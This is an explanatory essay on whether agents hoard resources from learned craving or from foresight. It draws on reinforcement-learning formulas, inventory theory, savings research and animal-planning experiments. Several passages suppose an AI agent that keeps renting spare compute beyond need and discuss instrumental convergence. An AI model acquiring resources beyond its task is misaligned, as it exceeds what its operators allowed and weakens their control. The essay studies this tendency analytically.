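Temporal-difference learning is a method by which an animal or program can learn to predict reward from experience, and it shows why the pigeons' tokens lost their value so fast. The learner keeps an estimate, called a value, of how much reward lies ahead from each step of a sequence. Whenever it moves from one step to the next, it compares its old estimate with what it has just found and closes part of the gap:

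new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of next step − old value)

The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the learner expected. The learning rate α sets how much of this error each update corrects. The discount γ makes later reward count for less.

Suppose a rat can press a lever to get a token and then exchange the token for food. Let α be 0.5, γ be 0.9 and the food be worth 1, with the values of pressing and of the token both starting at 0. On the first trial, the rat presses the lever and gets a token whose value is still 0, so the value of pressing stays at 0. When the rat exchanges the token for food, the prediction error is 1, and the token's value rises to 0.5.

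On the second trial, pressing produces a token worth 0.5, which is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 after discounting. The rat expected 0 from the lever, so the value of pressing rises by half the difference, to 0.225. The rat hasn't yet received any food on this trial, so the token alone has strengthened lever-pressing, which makes it a conditioned reinforcer. The food then raises the token's value to 0.75. After a third trial, the token stands at 0.875 and the lever at 0.45. If the food kept coming, they would settle at 1 and 0.9.

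Now suppose that from the fourth trial the token buys nothing, but the rat keeps pressing and trying to spend what it gets.

| Trial | Food? | Value of lever after the trial | Value of token after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | yes | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | no | 0.619 | 0.438 |
| 5 | no | 0.506 | 0.219 |
| 6 | no | 0.352 | 0.109 |

On the fourth trial the lever's value rises from 0.45 to 0.619, although no food comes. When the token appears, the rat has not yet discovered that it is worthless, so getting it still reinforces pressing the lever. Skinner's click worked the same way. But the token's value halves each time the rat fails to buy food, and the lever's value soon falls too. After ten such trials the token is worth less than 0.001. Psychologists call this weakening of behaviour extinction.

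In this model, the token has value only as an estimate of the food to come, and that value fades when the food stops. For a while the rat will still work for tokens that no longer bring food, and an observer who saw only the fourth trial might conclude that it craved them. Because the value fades, the model alone can't explain a lasting craving.

The model is too simple to explain why Wolfe's chimpanzees switched chips, because it leaves out thirst. A version that learned separate values for hungry days and thirsty days could explain it. The model also assumes that the rat keeps pressing and trying to spend the token. A learned value can't fall if the agent never tests it. This is probably why the dogs went on jumping a hurdle long after the shocks had ended, since they never stayed put long enough to find out that the shocks had stopped.

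### What could make a craving last?

Intermittent reward is the best-established way to slow extinction. After food stops, animals that received it for only some of their responses usually keep responding longer than animals that received it every time. The usual explanation is that they take longer to notice the change. If one token in ten buys food, a run of ten failures happens about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so it is no reason to give up. The simple model above doesn't capture this, because it would give such a token an average value of about 0.1 and still halve it after each failure. Real animals must be doing something more, such as judging whether the rule has changed. But intermittent reward only delays extinction, and an animal that persists because it hopes for the next reward still treats the token as useful, so its persistence isn't a craving in the sense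 that matters here.

In 1937, Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that outlive the needs they came from. His example was a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea as a wealthy man. Such motives are real, and most people can think of someone similar. But the term gives no mechanism, so it doesn't explain why the sailor's motive became independent when the pigeons' interest in tokens did not. The sailor may also have come to enjoy the sea for other reasons, in which case his wages brought him to it but did not make him like it.

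The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that the brain processes behind wanting something are partly separate from those behind enjoying it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve beside a full dish, but they still make the facial movements of pleasure when an experimenter puts sugar on their tongues. Berridge and Robinson propose that dopamine gives the cues for a reward "incentive salience", the power to attract attention and effort. A cue could then attract an animal strongly even if the reward is no longer very pleasant, and addicts often describe craving a drug they no longer enjoy much.

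Some of the clearest evidence that a cue can become attractive comes from experiments with rats. A lever slides into the cage, and shortly afterwards food drops into a tray, whether or not the rat touches the lever. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait. Others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and often gnaw it. Both kinds have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers treat the lever itself as worth having.

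In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine release in sign-tracking and goal-tracking rats. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* summarises their finding that, over six days of training, sign-trackers' dopamine response to the lever grew and their response to the food shrank, while goal-trackers showed no such shift. In that paper's own recordings, activity after the food dropped during the first day's session only in future sign-trackers, and it dropped most in the rats that later sign-tracked most.

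The sign-trackers' pattern closely resembles the prediction errors in the example above, where the error on eating fell from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 while the error on getting the token rose from 0 to 0.45. For this reason, many neuroscientists think that dopamine carries a prediction error. But goal-trackers also learned to predict the food, and their dopamine response stayed with the food. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review of animal and human research, argues that this is a problem for the view that dopamine only carries a prediction error, and that incentive salience fits the results better.

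Dopamine matters more for sign-tracking, but goal-tracking depends on it too. Flagel and colleagues found that rats needed dopamine to learn sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus*, by researchers involved in that work, still describes goal-tracking as independent of dopamine. That now looks too simple. When researchers blocked two types of dopamine receptor separately in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes*, they found that rats needed both types to learn to approach the lever and one of them, D1, to learn to approach the food.

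For resource-seeking, the more important question is whether the lever stays attractive when it no longer leads to anything the rat needs. Several studies found that sign-trackers are slower to stop after the food ends, or less affected when the food becomes unappealing. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* cites these studies but notes that Derman and colleagues have contested the claim. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* describes sign-tracking as the cue's learned attraction multiplied by the animal's current bodily need, so if the need is zero, the product is zero, however strong the attraction.

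For incentive salience to produce a lasting craving, the other factor would have to stay high without any need. Robinson and Berridge think this happens in addiction, where repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive for a long time. This is a serious proposal for cocaine, which acts directly on the dopamine system, but poker chips don't, and the evidence that they or money could have such an effect is much weaker. The rat experiments show only that the same training can make a cue attractive in itself to one animal and merely informative to another.

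### How training assigns credit in a neural network

Artificial agents can acquire lasting tendencies more easily than pigeons, because their learning can simply stop. Many neural networks learn from reward by policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly. The network tries an action, the training software scores the result, and the software then changes the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the action more or less likely next time:

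change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log-probability of the action

The baseline is usually the expected reward, so a reward above it makes an action more likely and a reward below it makes the action less likely. The gradient gives the direction to move each parameter to make the action more probable, and how strongly each parameter affects that probability.

Suppose a single parameter, θ, controls whether the craving agent from the compute example rents spare machines. The probability of renting is 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. The gradient after renting is then 1 minus that probability. With a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 and no baseline, one successful rental raises θ by 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. A second raises the probability to 0.71.

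Suppose that spare machines become useless and renting them earns nothing. With no baseline, a reward of zero leaves θ unchanged, so the agent keeps renting with probability 0.71. With a baseline of 0.8, the reward is below the baseline, so the probability falls to about 0.66, and more failures would lower it further. Whether the tendency fades therefore depends on details of the training method. Once training ends, θ stays fixed. A deployed language model may still decide against renting because of something it reads during a task, but failures won't weaken the underlying tendency unless someone trains the model again.

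A real network may have billions of parameters, and the software applies the same formula to all of them. The formula strengthens whatever internal computation made the rewarded actions more likely, regardless of whether it was a good reason for them. That computation could be a liking for spare capacity, a forecast of a busy Thursday, or both.

Credit can also go to actions that did nothing useful. In the simplest method, every action in a successful run gets a share. An agent that rented machines, renamed a file and finished its job early becomes slightly more likely to do all three. Over thousands of runs, the credit for renaming files should mostly cancel out, since renaming comes before failures as often as successes. The credit for gathering resources will not cancel out if resources help. Spare compute speeds up a billing job, a sales forecast and an image search alike, so all three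 can reinforce a general tendency to acquire it, much as the pigeons' white tokens were tied to both food and water. But a general habit of forecasting needs could be reinforced just as widely, so this gives no reason to expect a craving in particular.

Many systems also train a second network, called a critic, that estimates values by temporal-difference learning. The agent can then receive credit for renting machines as soon as it has them, before it finishes any job, just as the token strengthened lever-pressing before the food came. If the machines stop being useful while training continues, the critic's estimate will fall and the agent should eventually rent fewer of them. But developers normally keep only the policy when training ends. Game-playing agents that hoard keys show that a tendency learned in this general way can outlast its usefulness. If spare machines were useful in every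 training task, the agent never had anything like the pigeons' sessions with worthless tokens, and its training gave it no reason to stop collecting machines.

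## How does foresight lead an agent to gather what it does not yet need?

An agent that foresees a need can gather a resource even if it has never been rewarded for gathering. It predicts which situations may arise and what it will need in them, compares how hard it would be to get the resource now and later, and uses that comparison to decide whether to gather it now.

The forecasting agent from the compute example could do this with its order book and a list of prices. Suppose a spare machine costs 10 a day, so keeping one from Monday to Wednesday costs 30. If the agent gives the machine back, it thinks there is a 0.4 probability that it won't find another on Thursday, in which case a job will run late and cost 100. Giving the machine back therefore has an expected cost of 40, so the agent keeps it. If the probability were 0.2, the expected cost would be only 20 and the agent would give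 the machine back.

Foresight leads an agent to gather a resource early only when the resource may later be scarcer, more expensive or slower to get. If an agent has a machine on Monday and is certain to need one on Thursday, it should still return the one it has if machines will be easy to rent on Thursday morning.

### How large a reserve is worth holding

An agent seldom knows exactly how much it will need. Inventory theory has a rule for this case, called the newsvendor rule after the seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. The agent should add to its stock until

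probability that the stock covers demand = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

Suppose Thursday's demand for machine-hours follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each hour the agent is short costs 9, and each hour it doesn't use costs 1. If it holds 100 hours, it has an even chance of needing another, so adding one saves 4.5 on average and wastes 0.5. If it holds 140, the chance of needing another is about 2 per cent, so adding one saves about 0.2 on average and wastes nearly 1. The average saving equals the average waste when the stock covers demand with probability 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. On a normal curve, that is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent should hold 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126 hours.

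The agent holds 26 hours more than it expects to use, and some of them will go to waste on nine Thursdays in ten, even though it has no liking for spare machines. The size of the reserve is also a poor guide to motive. If a shortage cost 999 times as much as a surplus, the same agent should hold about 162 hours in total. If surplus hours cost nothing, the rule would set no upper limit, so an agent without any craving could reasonably take every machine on offer. However, a reserve based on foresight changes with the forecast. If the uncertainty doubles, the extra 26 hours become 51, and if the agent learns exactly what demand will be, the extra disappears.

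The rule also favours resources with many uses. Suppose the agent has four kinds of job, each with the demand just described. If each kind needs its own type of machine, the agent must hold about 26 spare hours for each, or 103 in all. If one type of machine can do all four jobs, and the demands are independent, a busy day for one job will often coincide with a quiet day for another. The standard deviation of total demand is then 40 hours, rather than the 80 obtained by adding the four separate standard deviations, and 51 spare hours are enough. This is one reason to expect agents with very different goals to gather the same general-purpose means, a thesis called instrumental convergence.

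### Saving against bad luck

Households have a similar problem with income. Precautionary saving is what people put aside because their future income or expenses are uncertain. In 1990 Miles Kimball showed that how strongly a risk makes people save depends on a property of their preferences that he called prudence, which is distinct from risk aversion, or how much they dislike the risk. If *u* is the utility of spending, prudence is −*u*‴/*u*″, while the usual measure of risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′.

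Suppose someone earns £100 this year and will earn either £50 or £150 next year, with equal chances. There is no interest, they care equally about both years, and an extra pound is worth 1/*c* to them when they spend *c*. If they save nothing, an extra pound is worth 0.01 this year and either 1/50 or 1/150 next year, which averages 0.013. They should move money into next year until this year's value equals next year's average, which happens when they save about £11. If they were sure to earn £100 next year, they would save nothing. If the value of an extra pound fell in a straight line as spending rose, they would still dislike the gamble, but it wouldn't make them save.

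Christopher Carroll's buffer-stock model, best known in its 1997 form, adds impatience. Carroll's consumers would like to spend now but fear a bad year, so they aim for a certain ratio of wealth to income. They save when they are below that target, because fear then outweighs impatience, and spend the excess when they are above it. The person Mill described has no such target, and wants money more as the desires it could satisfy fade.

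If people save as a precaution, they should save less when someone else carries the risk, and several studies found that they do. Taiwan introduced national health insurance in 1995, and Chou, Liu and Hammitt found that newly covered households saved less afterwards. Gruber and Yelowitz found that American families eligible for Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, held less wealth. The Medicaid result is harder to interpret because families with too much in savings could lose their eligibility, which gave them another reason not to save.

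Secure jobs should also reduce saving, but cautious people, who may save more anyway, tend to choose them. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln used German reunification to avoid this problem. East Germans had chosen their occupations under communism, when nearly every job was safe, so caution had little to do with who became a civil servant. After 1990, the civil servants among them built up less wealth than people whose jobs had become risky. These findings show that forecasts drive some saving. They don't establish what drives the rest, since a person who saves less after getting insurance may also like having money.

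### Do animals provide for needs they do not feel?

Many animals gather food months before they need it, but this alone doesn't show foresight. Yong (2008) notes in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* that migrating birds and hibernating bears are probably responding to present signs of a change in season. Natural selection favored these responses because they prepared animals for the season ahead. Scrub jays, members of the crow family that cache (hide) food to eat later, also cache stones. Their urge to cache therefore doesn't come from expecting to need what they hide, although foresight could still guide what they cache and where.

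The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. A hungry animal may work for food it will get later, but an animal that has just eaten will not provide for tomorrow's hunger. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, describe refuting this hypothesis as the field's gold standard. The reasoning is that an animal able to experience a future scene in imagination would feel some of the needs that go with it. A forecasted need, as defined here, does not require the agent to imagine the future scene. The forecasting agent predicts Thursday's shortage from an order book.

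Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge ran the best-known test in 2007, with eight western scrub jays. Each bird lived in a cage with a room at either end, one where it always got breakfast and one where it never did. After a night without food, it spent the morning shut in one of these rooms. Once the jays had spent three mornings in each, they received whole pine nuts one evening and could cache them in both rooms. Their food until then had been powdered, so they couldn't cache it. Yong reports that the jays put three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast.

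Raby suspected that the birds might associate that room with hunger. So in a second experiment, both rooms provided breakfast, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to cache peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room. They had only one chance to cache in each experiment, so they could not have learned from the results of earlier caching.

*Apes save tools for future use* (2006), by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, tested whether bonobos and orangutans would keep a tool they would need later. The apes had learned to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. In the procedure described in Science News' *Mental Leap*, an ape entered a room where a panel blocked the container and found the pipe alongside three useless objects. It could take something with it when it left. When it returned an hour later, the container was unblocked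 and the objects it had left behind were gone. Three bonobos and three orangutans each had sixteen trials. They succeeded seven times on average, though one succeeded fifteen times and another only twice.

The best-performing bonobo and orangutan then had to wait fourteen hours overnight. According to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, the orangutan, Dokana, brought back the right tool in seven of eleven trials. In the first test, she had once returned with the wrong tool and reshaped it until it worked. Another experiment showed that apes could choose correctly without seeing the container.

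*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) extended this work to five hand-raised ravens, four in each version of the task. Ravens cache food, but they do not usually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so they are unlikely to have an instinct for these tasks. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to swap a bottle cap for food. Later they chose from a tray that held the stone or the cap along with three useless objects, and had to wait before they could use the stone or cap. In two of the tests, the tray also held a treat they could eat at once, which was smaller and less attractive than the later reward.

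| Test, in the order run | Wait before use | Treat on tray? | Stone chosen | Cap chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | no | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 2 | 15 minutes | yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 3 | 17 hours | no | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 4 | almost none | yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Choosing at random would have been correct 20 to 25 per cent of the time. Every raven also chose correctly on its first trial in each version, before it could have learned anything from the waiting.

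Kabadayi and Osvath use the last test to argue against an explanation close to a learned craving. They reason that if the ravens valued the stone or the cap only for itself, they should have chosen it equally often whatever the delay. The ravens chose it over the treat about 73 per cent of the time when they had to wait and every time when they did not. This rules out a fixed attraction to the object. But the test without a wait came last, after dozens of rewarded trials, and on the way to the tray the birds had just walked past the box or the person who accepted caps, so practice or a reminder could have produced the difference.

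Only the jay experiments directly test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because they examine whether an animal will prepare for a future need. The two tool studies test preparation for a future opportunity, since the apes presumably already wanted grapes when they picked up the pipe, and the ravens were willing to eat the treat on the tray.

### The same choices without foresight

Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist then at the University of Louisiana, objected in 2006 that the apes had trained with the pipe but had no experience of the other objects, so they might have learned to associate having the pipe with getting grapes. Most of them did not bring the pipe back consistently until about halfway through the experiment, which he thought fitted gradual learning by association better than insight.

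In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) turned this objection into a simulation. His learner resembles the rat in the token example, except that it records both the value of doing something with an object, such as picking up the stone, and the value of the object or situation itself. Value passes back from the food to the box and then to picking up the stone, as it did from food to token to lever, and the learner never predicts anything beyond the next step.

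The simulated animals choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its recorded value. All the values start at 1, so with four objects on the tray, an animal has a one in four chance of choosing the right one. Once training has raised the value of taking the stone to, say, 5, while the useless objects stay at 1, the animal takes the stone about 95 per cent of the time. If the tray also holds a treat worth 2, it still takes the stone about 90 per cent of the time. In the model, this happens because the stone has become more attractive than the treat, though an observer would see a bird resisting temptation for the sake of a later reward.

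A delay makes little difference to such a learner, because it stores what it learns in long-term memory. A dog that has learned to put toys in a basket still knows how to do it the next day, and Lind argues that a raven carrying a stone overnight need not be doing anything more sophisticated.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, using the same learning settings throughout. They chose the right objects well above chance and reproduced the ravens' advantage over the apes, which in the model came from training. The ravens had 35 practice trials with the cap and time to discover that the other objects were useless, while the apes had as few as eleven trials with the pipe and no time to learn about the other objects. The simulation also reproduced the ravens' perfect score in the last test. A simulated raven that chose the stone got food every time if there was no wait, but only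 every second time if there was one. When Lind removed the value of objects, the model failed, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the treat.

The model fit worst for the experiment that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out association. In that test, an ape that brought the tool back got a reward without having to use it. If reward for carrying the tool were enough, the apes should have carried it as before, but two never did and the other two seldom did. Lind replies that the link between tool and reward was less clear in this version, and that a larger penalty for useless actions would improve the fit. That is reasonable, but Lind proposed the adjustment after seeing the result. The model also cannot produce Dokana's repair of the wrong tool, though a single incident is weak evidence.

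Lind concludes only that associative learning cannot be ruled out, and his simulations support this. They do not show that ravens lack foresight, since a planner would choose the same objects. Osvath and Kabadayi, replying to earlier critics, had defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures "outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no predisposition. Lind's learner exposes a weakness in this definition by meeting it even though, as he says, the learner cannot simulate different outcomes. Some researchers who favor foresight as an explanation accept that learning is hard to rule out. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans kept tokens to trade later, acknowledges that the apes may have picked the token because it was a heavily reinforced object.

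In Lind's account, the stone's value would fade if it stopped opening the box, as the value of the pigeons' tokens did, so wanting the stone is not a learned craving either. Such an animal gathers useful things because they led to food before, not because it predicts a need, and it does not keep valuing them once they are useless.

### Later tests

Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, tried to answer the objection that apes just pick up familiar tools. They gave 25 apes wooden boards, which were useless until an ape split them into sticks. For eight minutes the apes could see eight tubes but not reach into them, and then they had a short time to push out any grapes with the sticks. Each stick worked only once. Depending on the condition, an ape needed eight sticks, one stick or none. The apes prepared sticks mainly when they needed many, which suggests they were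 responding to the coming task. But they could see where the grapes were while they worked, so the sight of full tubes might have prompted behavior they had learned in training.

They also prepared fewer than two sticks per trial when they needed eight. By the reserve rule this could be sensible, because the most skilful apes could make a stick in five to ten seconds, and two minutes at the tubes left time to make more. However, when Bräuer and Call cut the time to 50 seconds, the apes did not prepare more. They seem to have foreseen that they would need sticks, but did not prepare for the number they would need.

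Lind's model does not include hunger, and he says caching is beyond its scope. Jays therefore remained the best candidates for real foresight. Two further studies, one on scrub jays and one on Eurasian jays, had tested future needs more directly. The experimenters let a jay eat its fill of one food, which dulls its appetite for that food but not for others, and then let it cache. Over several sessions, the jays came to cache the food they would want when they recovered their caches, even when they had little appetite for it while caching.

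In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) offer explanations for all these results that don't require foresight. A jay that finds the right food in a cache may remember hiding it there, which would make it more likely to repeat that choice. This explains the studies with several sessions but not Raby's, in which the birds cached only once. The alternative explanation for Raby's birds is compensatory caching, a tendency to put food where the bird has found least of it before. Spreading food out would protect it from thieves, so natural selection could have favoured this tendency without any forecasting by the birds.

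Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensatory caching would lead to opposite choices. Each jay visited one of three rooms a day for nine days, in the order A, B, C, and food was present every other day. A bird that started with food in room A found food there on days 1 and 7, in room C on days 3 and 9, and in room B only on day 5. A bird that compensates for past scarcity should therefore cache in B. But if the pattern continues, the bird will be in A on day 10 with nothing to eat, and in B on day 11 with food provided, so a planner should cache in A.

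The jays did neither. The researchers compared statistical models of where the birds had put the food, and the model in which the room made no difference had a probability of 0.72, against 0.16 for compensation and 0.002 for planning. In an earlier version with two foods, a model based on each bird's food preferences had a probability of 0.997. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because each experiment tested six birds once, and in the two-food version one bird cached nothing and another cached a single item. The birds also had to track two overlapping cycles from nine fifteen-minute visits, while Raby's jays had two-hour mornings in rooms that never changed. The study shows that Eurasian jays have no strong tendency to plan or compensate under these conditions, but it gives little reason to think Raby's result was wrong.

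A more troubling finding is that the breakfast experiment did not replicate in another species, the Canada jay, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review of research on the crow family. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, reply that six birds may have been too few. In their simulations, groups as small as those in the original studies reproduced the key statistical results only about half the time, even though the effects were built into the simulated birds.

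The same paper, which Nicola Clayton of Raby's experiment co-wrote, extends Lind's argument to caching. Brea and colleagues simulated 28 experiments using simulated birds that had memory and hunger but did not plan. When a simulated bird finds its cache, it recalls what it hid there, and success or failure then changes its tendency to cache that food in that place. The model has a second rule for experiments in which the birds never recover food. Under this rule, being hungry for a food near a possible cache site slowly raises the tendency to hide that food there. A bird that has spent three hungry mornings in a room will then cache more in it. The rule can also account for the peanuts and kibble, because a bird full of peanuts may still want kibble.

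With ten times as many simulated birds as real ones, the model reproduced 85 to 90 per cent of the main statistical results. A rival model that replayed past events to choose where to cache did no better. This is good evidence that the results of the jay experiments can be explained without foresight. It is weaker evidence about how jays work, because the researchers adjusted the model to each experiment separately. When they fitted one set of values to all 28 experiments, the model did not reproduce how much the results varied.

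Researchers still disagree about whether the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, counts the results with jays, apes and ravens as evidence against it, but does not discuss the simulations by Lind or by Brea and colleagues. Another review, *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, also takes as clear evidence against the hypothesis that jays apparently provide for needs they do not currently feel, but notes that rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail a related test that squirrel monkeys pass. The limitation that the hypothesis assigns to other animals also affects people. A strong present state such as thirst distorts their predictions of what they will want later, as *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow* explains.

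More experiments like the earlier ones are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the simulated birds pass them too. Brea and colleagues have proposed an experiment for which their two models should predict different results, and they expect a moderate number of birds to be enough.

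## How can an observer tell a learned craving from a plan?

Suppose an agent holds 126 machine-hours for a Thursday on which it expects to use 100. Under the reserve rule, a planner should hold exactly that many if a shortage is nine times as bad as a surplus, and one could justify almost any larger hoard by imagining some need for it. An observer who knows only how much the agent holds therefore learns very little about why.

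The same difficulty arises for any behavior, not just hoarding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a decision procedure, which turns wants into actions with whatever biases the agent has. They prove that for any reward function and any policy (what the agent would do in every situation), some decision procedure turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a decision procedure can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The 126 hours therefore fit an agent that loves machines and picks the best action, an agent that hates machines and picks the worst, and an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann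 argue that odd explanations like these are among the simplest. More observation doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the agent's full policy.

This rules out only inference without assumptions. The tests below assume that an agent that wants a resource purely for some use will no longer give anything up to get it once the agent knows the use is gone. An observer who accepts this assumption can change the use and watch how the agent responds.

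Measuring how hard an agent works is not a reliable way to tell a craving from a plan. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses counting how many times a language model measures a block's height before settling on an estimate. More measurements might indicate more commitment to the task, but language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, and the count doesn't distinguish that from deliberate effort.

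### Spoiling the food

In the classic experiment of this kind, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food, by making them ill after they ate it, and made the others averse to the free food in the same way. When they put the rats back with the lever, which now produced nothing, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

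Both groups had been ill and had gone off a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The lever also had to stop producing food, because otherwise the rats could have learned from each unpleasant mouthful to press less, as the rat in the token example learned from each failed purchase. To press less without tasting the food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and they call behaviour that changes in this way goal-directed.

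Adams reported in 1982 that practice changes the result. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back after he spoiled the food, but those that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of what it leads to.

A habit of acquiring something is different from a craving for it. Cancelling the Thursday jobs, the closest equivalent to spoiling the food, doesn't distinguish them, because an agent that rents machines out of habit and an agent that craves machines will both keep renting. The observer can tell them apart by having the supplier accept orders and send nothing. The agent with the habit keeps ordering, while the agent with the craving tries another supplier because its orders no longer bring what it wants. Psychologists have a related test,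 contingency degradation, in which responding prevents the reward from arriving.

### Trying to give people habits

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that practice has the same effect on people. Their volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had practised for three days kept pressing. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five experiments in which practice failed to produce habits, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

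In one of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. Some had practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist in plain view. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, while responses for the other wrist hardly changed. The extra practice made no significant difference. In another, 43 people earned fictitious coins until the experimenters announced a stock market crash, after which some coins lost them points. People were no worse at ignoring the bad coins when they had practised 160 times with a symbol than when they had practised 32 times. In one of the snack experiments, the three-day group had pressed about 11,400 times on average and the one-day group about 2,100, yet both cut back on the snack they had just eaten.

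Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, and some took 254. We can also learn little about money people have used all their lives from coins they have known for three days.

Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, likewise found that extra training made no difference. But even after one day of practice, most of their participants kept pressing for a snack they had already eaten their fill of, and both teams concluded that one day was enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They cite a study of smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted but still worked for more cigarettes because they knew the craving would return. If this is right, the two teams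 mistook a forecasted need for a habit.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that stood for real money, and told 107 students that one of the two would now reduce their earnings, so they had no reason to stockpile it. Extra training again had no effect, and 71 students clearly changed their behaviour, including 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. Students who still rated the bad outcome as relatively pleasant changed less, and some seem to have misunderstood the instructions. The same pattern appeared in the two earlier teams' data. But the correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.3, and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence.

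Practice seems to build habits in people, but these habits are hard to see when people have time to think. Hardwick and colleagues taught people which key to press for each of four symbols and then swapped two of the keys. Those who had practised for four days pressed the old keys more often than those who had practised once, but only when they had to answer quickly. People who stop working for a worthless outcome may therefore be overriding a habit. Contingency degradation seems no better at revealing habits, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

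### Separating stored values from planning

A devaluation test gives one result each time the experimenter changes a reward's value. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a game called the two-step task, which provides evidence about planning on every round. The player first chooses between two symbols. Symbol A leads to a red screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and symbol B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, whose chances of paying out money drift slowly during the game.

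Suppose the player chooses A, lands on blue by chance, and wins. An agent that strengthens whatever came before a reward will now be more inclined to choose A. A planner should switch to B, because B is the better way to reach blue. If every value starts at 0.5 and the win raises the value of blue to 0.7, the planner works out

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

value of B = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

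An agent that only stores values might instead raise A's value to 0.7 and leave B's at 0.5. Researchers call this learning model-free and the planner's learning model-based, because the planner uses a model of what leads where.

Seventeen people played 201 rounds each, and their choices showed both reinforcement and planning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as reinforcement predicts, but the effect was smaller if they had reached the winning screen by the unusual route, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two to each player's choices, and the median weight was 61 per cent on stored values and 39 per cent on planning.

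That mixture may partly reflect people's confusion about the task. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions chose mainly by planning, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. They also showed that someone who only plans, but misunderstands the game, can appear to use both kinds of learning. They had rewritten the instructions as a story about causes and effects in a physical system after an earlier version produced results that neither kind of learning could explain, as they describe in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*.

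An agent that never looks ahead can also look like a planner. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated an agent that learns a fixed response to each possible result, such as choosing B after a win on blue. Its behaviour looked like planning under the usual analysis. They also found that planning brings little benefit in the original game. Their best planner and their best simple model-free learner each won about 56 per cent of rounds, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. A later version, in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, occasionally reverses which choice usually leads where. After a reversal, the fixed responses stop working, while a planner only has to update its model.

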